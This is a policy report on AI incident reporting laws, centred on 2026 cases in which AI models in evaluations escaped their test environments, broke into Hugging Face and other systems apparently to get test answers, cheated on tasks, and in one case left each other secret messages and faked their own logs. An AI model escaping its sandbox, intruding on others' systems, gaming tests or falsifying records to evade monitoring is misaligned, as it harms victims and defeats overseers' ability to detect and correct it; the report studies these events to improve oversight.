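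The survey found 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of reporting. It recorded whether each one specified who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due and what happens to those who don't file. Nineteen set no consequence for not filing, and only three set both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those three are the EU's rules on high-risk systems, and the third requires Brazilian courts to report problems with generative AI within 72 hours.

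Schwab and colleagues also counted three provisions, all from the EU, that are binding, in force and aimed at AI providers. That count seems too high, because two of the three cover high-risk systems, whose providers won't have to report anything until December 2027 at the earliest. Only Article 55 currently binds a developer in practice, and it is the only one of the three without a numeric deadline.

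India's AI governance guidelines propose a national incident database that deliberately carries no threat of penalties, in the hope that companies will be more open. This is defensible, because penalizing companies for what they admit can discourage them from looking for problems. The gap in South Korea's rules looks less intentional. The country's binding AI law has a computing threshold but creates no channel for reporting incidents, and Korea's only reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies.

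Those Korean guidelines do more about near misses than the EU rules. They ask a financial company to report immediately if an AI incident that could escalate into systemic risk may occur. The EU's Code defines near misses, but a developer only has to act on one if it has reasonable grounds to believe the event materially undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable. The developer makes that judgement itself, as a firm does when it relies on a harm exception in a breach notification law. No jurisdiction in the survey had a binding duty to report near misses.

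Several countries handle AI incidents through reporting systems built for other problems, such as cyberattacks, financial crime or data breaches. This is quick to set up, and the regulator already knows the companies involved. But these systems usually keep their original rules for what must be reported. Under data breach rules, for example, a company whose AI system injures someone without exposing personal data may not have to report it.

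## The 2026 AI incidents that California's law did not cover

SB 53 had been in force for six months when two OpenAI models got out of a test and broke into another company's servers. Cal OES later said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. Most of what the public knows about it comes from the victim, from OpenAI and from investigators OpenAI invited.

### From the break-in to the disclosures

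OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safety filters that normally block such behaviour, and it ran the models in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to do this. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, dates the activity to 9–13 July and cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions. The disclosures came in this order:

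- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had stopped the intrusion itself, before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test.
- **20 July:** OpenAI disclosed a separate escape by an unreleased model, which had posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.
- **21 July:** OpenAI said that its models were behind the Hugging Face attack.
- **30 July:** Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests.
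- **By 10 August:** Meta had disclosed a similar incident.
- **4 September:** Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident in May, in which its agents had taken over a German website.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 logs of its own tests, where it found its three cases. In testimony recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Anthropic's Kyla Guru said that a test environment run by an outside partner had been connected to the internet by mistake, and that the models had not escaped. One of the models wasn't a frontier model, so SB 53 might not have applied to it however much harm it did.

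How quickly an incident became public may have depended on the victim. Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it, so OpenAI could hardly expect its role to stay secret. The German website was dormant, and about four months passed before the public heard of it. The earlier model of reporting predicts this pattern when there is no penalty for silence. Anthropic's disclosure fits the model less well, because the company looked for incidents and published what it found.

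### Applying California's definition

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told two Assembly committees that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. He added that the public knew of the incidents through voluntary disclosure, not because the law required it.

Snow didn't go through the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four parts require harm, and the Hugging Face attack meets none of those three. Nobody was hurt, which rules out the parts on model weights and on loss of control. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, declined to say whether the company had lost control in the legal sense, but that part doesn't apply without an injury either way. The attack does resemble one of the law's catastrophic risks, a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, but it was far below the required scale.

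The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer, even if no harm results. The Assembly's background paper listed only death, injury and damage above $1 billion, and left this part out, although the case for reporting was strongest under it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) split this part into three conditions and found each uncertain.

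One condition is that the model used deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, outsiders didn't know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the investigation found the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Both behaviors look a lot like deception.

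The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, this excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, which fits the wording better. They point out that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

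Finally, the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this condition is the hardest to meet because the damage was small and any link to mass casualties is remote. Lindsay, however, told the committees that the incident showed AI can now carry out a cyberattack from start to finish on its own.

Cal OES's conclusion is therefore defensible, but it depends on a judgement about future risk, and Snow announced it before the finding about faked logs came out. A spokesperson later told Pho that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which doesn't address deception.

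The deadline makes this part of the definition awkward to apply. If OpenAI's 15 days ran from 21 July, they ended on 5 August, weeks before the outside investigators published their findings. OpenAI had the logs and may have known sooner, but a developer in doubt can reasonably say it is still investigating.

### Reports to the European Commission

Officials told Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the European Commission before going public (Foo, 2026). Unlike a briefing, a formal report includes a root cause and corrective measures, and none is publicly known for the Hugging Face attack. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

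In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report on the German website. It wouldn't give the filing date, which TNW points out is what matters. As a signatory of the Code of Practice, OpenAI had at most 15 days to report. A report filed in May would suggest that the system worked, but one filed after the press found out would suggest that it didn't.

The Commission also said that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI therefore may or may not have broken the rules by not filing one.

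The Commission gained its enforcement powers only after the Hugging Face attack, and The Next Web reported that the unit that uses them had 36 staff. By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the companies had volunteered documents that the Office found insufficient.

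*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. One possible objection is that Article 55 may not cover models used only inside a company. That would be a weak defence for the Hugging Face attack, because one of the two models was publicly released, even if the version under test ran without its usual safeguards.

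### Proposals for a wider trigger

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

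The Hugging Face attack was not reportable under SB 53 because the law requires harm. OpenAI's definition would remove that requirement for one kind of event. Extending the law to unreleased models would not have been enough, because SB 53's form already includes a question about internal use, so the duty isn't limited to released products.

Arnold and Llerena suggest going further and requiring reports of events that are unexpected, indicate advanced capabilities in fields such as hacking and biology, or reveal failures of safety or security. The table applies both proposals to the known incidents. The results are rough because nobody has turned either proposal into a statute.

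| Incident | SB 53 | OpenAI's proposal | Arnold and Llerena's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | No, according to Cal OES | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic models get into three organisations' systems | No | Probably | Yes |
| OpenAI agents take over a dormant German website | No | Doubtful, unless it held confidential information | Yes |
| Unreleased OpenAI model leaves its test environment and posts to GitHub | No | Probably not | Yes |

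OpenAI's wording would cover its most famous incident but might not cover either of the company's other two in the table. Arnold and Llerena's wording would cover all four incidents, and possibly many more. They mention a METR report that models routinely tried to cheat on METR's hardest tasks. If each attempt counted as a safety failure, a developer might have to report thousands of them. Arnold and Llerena suggest limiting the burden by allowing periodic and aggregated reports, and by letting a regulator stop requiring reports of event types it already understands.

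Requiring companies to report more kinds of incidents would add little information if California kept its four-item form, because OpenAI's public statement of 21 July already included most of what the form requires.

Snow said that OpenAI had detected similar behaviour in the weeks before the attack. But the METR and Redwood investigators looked only at 26 June to 13 July, and Pho reports that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how effectively it had investigated. A company that discloses voluntarily can set such limits, which is a good reason to create a legal duty to disclose more.

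Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, changed his emphasis over the summer. In late July he told KQED that he still thought the law was strong. By September he was telling Pho that SB 1047, his earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. Wiener may be right, but he wrote both bills and was running for Congress. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated.

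Newsom then ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the September order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The order also convened four outside experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. Their report came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), its main proposals are that the state expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. The announcement doesn't name a new trigger for incident reports.

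### Subpoenas as a second route

Investigators can also demand information about incidents that no reporting law covers. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) describes two such efforts, one by the FTC and one by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

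A subpoena has some advantages over SB 53. The FTC can ask about an incident of any size, including an undisclosed one, and about what managers knew. But its demands came months after the events, and an agency usually needs some reason for suspicion before it investigates, so subpoenas are a poor way to find incidents that a company has not disclosed.

Investigations may also discourage other companies from disclosing incidents. Within four months of its July disclosure, OpenAI had received demands from the AI Office, the FTC and Bonta. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that Bonta sued the company in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the attack. Arnold and Llerena had warned that while reporting stays voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. Hugging Face had already made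 the attack on it public, so OpenAI might have faced much of this scrutiny even if it had said nothing. A developer whose victim hasn't noticed an attack might avoid that scrutiny by staying silent.

### No published count of reports

At the August hearing, the privacy committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked Snow whether Cal OES had received any reports under SB 53, and Snow did not give a number. As of early December 2026, neither Cal OES nor the EU AI Office had published a count. In November the AI Office was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, which suggests that it could not tell from their filings. The governor's announcement refers to "dozens of recent incidents", but that isn't a count of reports to the state.

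Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries could mention incidents that fall below the reporting threshold, but outsiders can't check because the summaries are also exempt from public records requests.

Even a published count of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that no event met the definition, that developers misjudged an event, or that they ignored the law. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

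A single incident is enough to show a gap in a reporting trigger, because the facts can be compared directly with the law's wording. By that test, SB 53's trigger is too narrow for its purpose, which *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, describes as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. Here, that evidence came from outside the law's reporting system.

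These incidents don't show how many reports a wider trigger would produce, because the known cases are only those that someone noticed and made public. They also don't show that SB 53 failed to make AI development safer, because models were becoming much better at hacking during the same months and there is no comparable group of developers without the law. Anthropic found its cases only after it went looking, so the number of known incidents could have risen in the summer of 2026 even if models weren't escaping more often.

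## Which findings carry over to AI incident reporting

Most of what researchers know about breach notification laws concerns how people outside the firm react when they learn of a breach. Under the AI laws, a handful of developers report to an official, usually in confidence, so people outside may never hear of the incident. A finding about breach laws carries over only if the step it describes, such as outsiders learning of the incident, also happens under the AI laws.

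### The three channels under confidential reporting

In the table, "evidence" means a known AI incident or the wording of a law supports the entry. "Analogy" means the entry is based on a finding from data breaches or another industry.

| Channel | Step | Under the AI laws | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution | People at risk get a warning | Developers mostly don't have to warn anyone | Evidence |
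| | They protect themselves | Many consumers did nothing after a breach | Analogy |
| Deterrence | Managers expect the incident to come out | Officials learn of it, but the public may not | Evidence |
| | Exposure is expensive | Subpoenas and a lawsuit followed OpenAI's disclosure | Evidence, from one company |
| | Developers spend more on safety | Breach laws seem to have changed security practice modestly | Analogy |
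| Learning | Reports explain the cause | The EU's Code requires this and California's form doesn't | Evidence |
| | Other developers see the lessons | Neither the EU nor California requires this | Evidence |
| | Someone changes a practice | Anthropic searched its logs after OpenAI's disclosure, and airlines learn from reports | Evidence from one case, plus analogy |

AI incident reporting would mostly not help people take precautions, because the people at risk get no warning. The main exception might be warnings to other organisations. The known victims of the 2026 incidents included companies and a website, and a company with security staff can do more with a warning than a consumer who has never heard of a credit freeze. A duty to tell the affected organisation promptly would be the nearest equivalent of a breach letter, but consumer surveys are a poor guide to how well it would work.

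A reporting mandate is a weak deterrent unless incidents later become public. Customers, investors and lenders can't punish a developer for an incident they don't know about, and even public data breaches lowered share prices by less than 1 percent on average. If incidents stay confidential, the remaining penalty is the fine for hiding one. In California that fine is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the $500 million in revenue above which a developer counts as large. EU fines can reach 3 percent of turnover, so they are more likely to influence developers.

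Public exposure can hurt a developer much more than California's fine, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face attack, but SB 53 didn't make that attack public. The law would deter developers only if they expected their confidential reports to become public later, and that expectation would also make them less willing to file.

The case for AI incident reporting therefore depends mostly on learning from incidents, which breach researchers hardly tested. The best evidence from AI is that Anthropic searched its own logs and disclosed three cases within nine days of OpenAI's statement. This supports the idea that developers can learn from each other's failures, but it happened because OpenAI spoke publicly. If OpenAI had only filed a confidential report with Cal OES, Anthropic would probably have had nothing to react to.

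Developers can also share lessons privately. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how the companies implement and use the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether it would serve the same purpose as a reporting law.

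### How broad the trigger should be

Breach research offers little help in choosing between a narrow trigger and a broad one. Bisogni and colleagues estimated that harm exceptions cut reported breaches by about a fifth, but the effect disappeared when they left out finance and business. Romanosky and colleagues found that stricter laws did no better than weaker ones at reducing identity theft. Supporters of a broad AI trigger therefore have to rely mainly on what other industries have learned from near misses.

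Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim review nine of those industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They cite a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues in which about 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. If the hospital had collected only reports of major harm, it would have missed more than 99 percent of those incidents. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events.

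Nobody knows the ratio for AI. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. But if officials collect data only after harm on the scale of SB 53's catastrophic risks, they will learn the cause too late.

A near miss is useful only if it shares a cause with the disaster that officials want to prevent. An unintended route from a test environment to the internet is a good example, since the same mistake could let out a model that does far more damage. It's less clear what officials would learn from a report that a model cheated on a coding test.

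Opponents of broad reporting duties worry first about the burden. Sidhu and colleagues describe the concern that more reports mean more work for companies and authorities, especially if officials have to review each one by hand. Wei and Heim warn that a low reporting threshold can bring in many reports of doubtful value. A company that faces a fine for not reporting may also report everything to be safe, which makes serious cases harder to find. Industry raised a similar objection to an early version of California's new breach deadline.

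There is also a case for moving slowly. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, warns that responding too early can entrench ineffective policies, but also that delay could leave society exposed to serious risks. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued for voluntary reports to the federal government, which it thought would inform policymakers while preserving valuable uses of AI.

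The burden on companies is a weaker objection to AI incident reporting than to breach notification, because SB 53 covers so few companies. A loose definition of an incident could still flood the receiving office with minor reports, but the periodic totals that Arnold and Llerena suggest would solve much of this problem. According to the Carnegie report, California has to decide early how to sort incident information.

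Voluntary reporting has a poor record in health care, where Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that it missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. They propose a hybrid system with three parts:

- mandatory reports of specified incidents by companies
- voluntary reports of incidents outside the mandate
- reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs

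According to Sidhu and colleagues, Dixon and Frase argued in a later paper for mandatory reporting of near misses and of all incidents, whatever their severity. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, also recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, and recommends explicitly including incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

A trigger must also be clear, because companies can exploit a vague one. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers responded to unclear federal rules on which defect documents they had to hand over. The manufacturers denied that defects existed or affected safety, and one later recalled cars for the same problems investigators had identified.

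Clear definitions are hard to write. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework for relying on terms such as "critical safety incident" and "loss of control" before their meanings are settled. It notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the definition of what companies must report was still not settled.

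California seems likely to widen its definition of a reportable incident. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed by the governor in September, asked for recommendations on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. A list of named events would be easier to apply than SB 53's test of materially increased catastrophic risk, but a list based on one summer's incidents could miss new kinds.

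A reasonable compromise would require full reports for harm and for a short list of serious near misses, such as a model leaving its test environment or someone stealing its weights. Developers could report the rest as quarterly totals. Officials could then notice new patterns without reading a full account of every failed safeguard.

### Who should receive the reports

The requirement to notify a state regulator is the provision of breach notification laws with the best evidence behind it. Kesari estimated that it cut identity theft complaints by about a tenth, and Wei and Heim suggest that deterrence might explain the drop. If they're right, the finding supports sending AI incident reports to an office that can punish developers.

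A reporting system meant for learning should send reports to an office that can't issue fines, because people are less candid with one that can. Wei and Heim found that few systems combine learning with accountability, since each goal calls for a different design. They add that a regulator may not want reports that reflect badly on its own work. Aviation separates the two roles. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects voluntary safety reports, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the rules.

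None of the AI laws creates such a separation, so a cautious company will write each report expecting enforcers to read it. Cal OES can't collect SB 53's penalties itself, but it can pass a report to the attorney general, who can. Illinois requires companies to report directly to its attorney general, and the EU's AI Office both receives reports and imposes fines.

Dixon and Frase propose adding an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, as investigative boards do in transport. GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and notes that the EU doesn't require them. The Hugging Face attack supports the case for independent investigations. Outside investigators found evidence of deception, but they had agreed to limits on what they would examine.

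AI incident investigation is still immature, as Wei and Heim acknowledge, and a permanent agency might have few suitable staff. That seems a better reason to start small than to investigate only when the developer invites investigators. A state could hire outside experts for one or two cases a year and give them the power to demand logs.

Officials also need reports from people who don't work for AI developers, because some harms are spread across so many users that no developer can see them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

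A government portal won't collect many of these reports by itself. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll of consumers who had reported product problems. Of these consumers, 81 percent had told the retailer or service provider, 26 percent the manufacturer and only 10 percent a government agency. Cal OES accepts confidential reports from the public, but requiring developers to pass on serious complaints would probably capture more incidents.

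Adding recipients makes more work for those who must report. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, spread over 22 agencies and sometimes overlapping. One way to avoid duplicate reports is to follow the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes a single report and sends it to whichever agencies need it. AI developers will soon have to report to offices in the EU, California, New York and Illinois. A common form would reduce their work and make the reports easier to compare.

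### How quickly developers should report

Deadlines for breach letters start when the firm discovers the breach, but in the letters Bisogni analysed, most of the delay came before discovery. Kesari linked numeric deadlines to fewer complaints, but too few states had such deadlines for this to be strong evidence. Neither result helps in choosing between California's 15-day and New York's 72-hour deadlines for reporting AI incidents.

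The reasons for a short deadline are different for AI. An early report might let officials warn other companies while an agent is still active, and it gives a developer less time to settle on a convenient account. But a company may know very little after three days, which is a reason for a longer deadline. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open-ended questions can produce uninformative reports unless an investigation follows.

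Developers can meet both needs by reporting in stages, with a brief notice first and the causes later. Wei and Heim think this may suit serious AI incidents because the systems are complex. The EU already uses staged reporting, while California makes the second stage optional. In the Hugging Face case, a form filed within 15 days would probably have left out much of what the outside investigators later found.

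An incident report can be no better than the logs it relies on, so GovAI recommends specifying what data developers must preserve. EU rules require companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, but Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that this may be too short if an attacker compromises an agent gradually. They also recommend tamper-resistant records, which seems sensible because the investigators found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own logs.

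Strict deadlines can backfire, since in Perdikakis's model a firm that misses one may never disclose. Officials could reduce this risk by making the penalty for reporting late much smaller than the penalty for not reporting. Aviation regulators go further and reward people who report on time.

### Penalties and protection

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is the usual model for reporting without punishment. TinyFish's commentary *what the evidence list actually defines* summarises the terms of ASRS and compares it with a scheme for AI. The FAA waives fines for inadvertent violations if the person responsible reports within ten days. Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders don't qualify. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter and keeps no copy.

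ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975 and, according to Wei and Heim, has produced safety information that other sources lacked. They attribute its success to its protections for reporters and to the industry's early involvement in the design. Both probably helped, but protection isn't enough by itself. Only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined a railroad version of the system, also run by NASA, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

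Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI. Developers compete over information they would have to share. They also have almost no labour unions, and unions help run some of the FAA's other programmes. A close relationship between a regulator and the few companies it oversees could also lead to regulatory capture, in which the regulator starts to serve the industry.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System takes reports from individuals such as pilots, while the AI laws require companies to report. The nearest equivalent in AI would be protection for employees who report incidents their employer won't. Removing an employee's name from a report may not hide who wrote it, since there are few AI developers and only a few people may know about the incident.

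Employees matter because California has few other ways to find a concealed incident. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. Employees who are unsure whether the law protects them have a good reason to stay silent.

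EU aviation law is a better model than ASRS for requiring companies to report incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues point to Regulation 376/2014, which combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with a "just culture", in which people aren't punished for honest mistakes. The regulation also requires authorities to remove identifying details. This shows that a legislature can require reports and still protect the people who make them.

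The breach evidence does not clearly support relying on larger fines. Bisogni and colleagues found that neither penalty caps nor a right to sue clearly affected reporting. The earlier model also suggests that detecting more concealed incidents would do more to encourage reporting than modestly raising SB 53's $1 million cap.

Supporters of protection want to make reporting less risky. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests shielding companies from legal liability for taking part in reporting. For a voluntary scheme, it proposes that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which protect companies that meet certain conditions. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72 percent of physicians said they'd be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports.

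The main objection to immunity is that it gives a company less reason to prevent incidents, as Guerrero and Innes found for sweeping immunity in their pollution study. Doctors' answers to a survey also don't show how AI companies would behave. The refundable payment would still require someone to judge whether a developer had acted in good faith, which is difficult if the developer is hiding incidents.

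Under a narrower safe harbour, investigators couldn't use a developer's incident report as evidence against it, but they could still act on evidence from elsewhere, and concealment would carry a heavy penalty. Lawyers would argue over what investigators might have found without the report. Even so, this seems better than treating a developer that reports an incident as harshly as one that conceals it.

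Voluntary searches of old logs deserve particular protection. Anthropic had no legal duty to examine its test logs, and if it expects to be punished for what it finds, it may not look next time. Companies that fear lawsuits may also deliberately keep fewer records, a problem Wei and Heim note in cybersecurity, citing Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods.

### What to publish

The breach studies suggest that publishing incidents makes them more visible. It is less certain that anyone learns from the published records, because Vaaler and Greenwood found that many states' archives were missing or contained too little to be useful.

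The case for secrecy is stronger for AI incidents than for data breaches. Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on 23 experts, warn that a full report on an AI agent could expose a company's intellectual property. An attacker might break into a system to force its owner to file a revealing report. Publishing only totals may not be enough, because a competitor could submit crafted reports and then infer details of someone else's incident from the totals. They also warn that fear of exposure can cause under-reporting, and cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent.

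A small risk that filing a report will expose an incident can outweigh the penalty for concealing it. Suppose the $20 million incident has a 10 percent chance of coming out anyway, and the fine for concealment is $1 million. Reporting saves the company $100,000 in expected fines, but if filing raises the chance of exposure by half a percentage point, the added risk costs $100,000 on average and cancels the saving. With a $15 million fine, the company could accept an increase of up to 7.5 points. A state that keeps its fines low therefore has to be very good at keeping reports confidential.

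Secrecy can also protect companies at the public's expense. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public. Complete confidentiality would undermine SB 53's purpose of generating evidence for future policy, because researchers and other governments couldn't use evidence kept within a state office.

Officials can reduce the conflict by separating what developers must preserve, what they must report and what the public can see. The public version could leave out attack methods and describe the mistake that made the incident possible. For Anthropic's tests, other developers could learn what to check from one sentence explaining that an outside partner's environment was accidentally connected to the internet.

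Detailed statistics are harder to anonymise. Suppose California receives 12 reports in a year from five developers and sorts them into six categories. The average category would contain two reports, and anyone who follows the industry might guess whose they are. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend categories broad enough that each contains enough reports. That would mean combining several years of reports, or combining California's reports with those of other states. California could still publish the total number of reports every year with little risk.

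The evidence somewhat favors publishing a short account of each serious incident over complete confidentiality, because Anthropic's search is the clearest known case in which one developer's disclosure led another to act. A single case can't show that this would happen regularly, but if reports stay secret, nobody outside can find out whether it does.

### Measuring the effect of the laws

Comparing states, as breach researchers did, won't work for frontier AI. A few global companies run the same models everywhere, so California's law covers the same behaviour as New York's and Illinois's. Smaller developers aren't a suitable comparison group either, since their models are less capable and probably cause fewer incidents with or without a law.

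The EU's rules for high-risk systems offer a better chance to measure the effect of reporting because they cover many companies. The rules start eight months earlier for sensitive uses than for regulated products, and only the sensitive uses are subject to reporting in those months. But other safety duties start on the same dates, so researchers would be measuring the combined effect of reporting and those duties. A hiring tool and a medical device can also cause very different kinds of harm, so it is doubtful that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the rules.

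Whatever comparison they use, researchers need outcomes that don't depend on the reporting duty. They could count intrusions that victims detect themselves, as Hugging Face did. But victims would need to know that an AI agent was responsible and whose agent it was, which is difficult today. More reliable attribution of agents, which GovAI recommends, would therefore help measurement as well as enforcement.

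Public databases are easier to use but can be badly misleading. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared one of them, the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news coverage, with California's collision reports for self-driving cars from 2019 to early 2025. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year.

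The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12). Sorting each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", gave the same result from both sources in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. The comparison may exaggerate the disagreement, because the public database also included incidents outside California and some involving human-supervised Teslas. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge an AI law by the number of news stories.

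Incident counts also need to be divided by a measure of use. In the same study, the number of incidents in the public database stayed about flat while the rate per million miles seemed to fall, though the fall could easily have been chance (p = 0.27). If developers run ten times as many agents and incidents double, the count rises even though each agent has become much safer.

Anthropic's search suggests a similar measure for AI tests. The search found three cases in about 141,000 logs, or about one in 47,000. If every developer searched its logs the same way and published both counts each quarter, outsiders could follow the rate over time. Developers would first have to agree on what counts as one case. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs, or that affects many people, is one incident or several.

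Audits could show how many incidents developers leave out of their reports. At a rate of one incident per 47,000 logs, an auditor who checked 2,000 logs at random would have about a 4 percent chance of finding one. To have a 95 percent chance, the auditor would need to check about 141,000 logs, as many as Anthropic searched. Auditors would therefore need software that searches every log, or a good way to choose suspicious ones. California could use the independent verification organisations it is starting to certify for these audits, and the executive order requires the state to publish its criteria for them by 1 May 2027.

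Another method estimates the incidents that nobody reported from the overlap between two lists. Biologists use it to count animals, and call it capture-recapture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Cal OES has reports of 40 incidents in a year, a public database has 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The database caught 12 of the 40 reported incidents, or 30 percent. If it also caught 30 percent of all incidents, the total is 30/0.3, which is 100. The formula is

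total = (first list × second list) / overlap = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 of the estimated 100 are missing from both. Developers reported 12 of the 30 incidents in the database, which suggests that the law collects reports of an estimated 40 percent of all incidents.

| Incidents on both lists | Estimated total | Estimated share reported to the state |
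|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 20 percent |
| 12 | 100 | 40 percent |
| 20 | 60 | 67 percent |

The estimate is valid only if the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This is doubtful here. A developer has little reason to hide an incident that is already in the news, so publicised incidents will tend to be on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. If confidentiality kept reported incidents out of the news, the estimate would be too high. The first problem seems more likely, so 100 would probably be an underestimate.

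Because the numbers are small, the 95 percent interval for this example runs from roughly 65 to 130 even if the lists are independent. The estimate also excludes incidents that nobody could have detected. A third list, such as one compiled from victims' reports, would help researchers check whether the first two are independent.

Aviation shows that combining several sources can capture most incidents. Wei and Heim cite Dolbeer's estimate that the FAA's systems captured 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of all reports and added details to another 7 percent. Reports of AI incidents are harder to match across sources than reports of wildlife strikes, which involve an identifiable aircraft and a known date.

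If the state's reports are confidential, outsiders can't match them against a public database, but Cal OES could do so and publish only the overlap and the totals. If the estimated reporting rate rose from 40 to 60 percent after California widened its reporting trigger, researchers could allow for that when interpreting a rise in reports, whereas breach researchers never had such estimates.

Researchers would need a baseline to measure the effect of an AI incident reporting mandate. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and nobody systematically counted incidents before then. Developers' old test logs may record those incidents, but someone would have to search the logs before the companies delete them.
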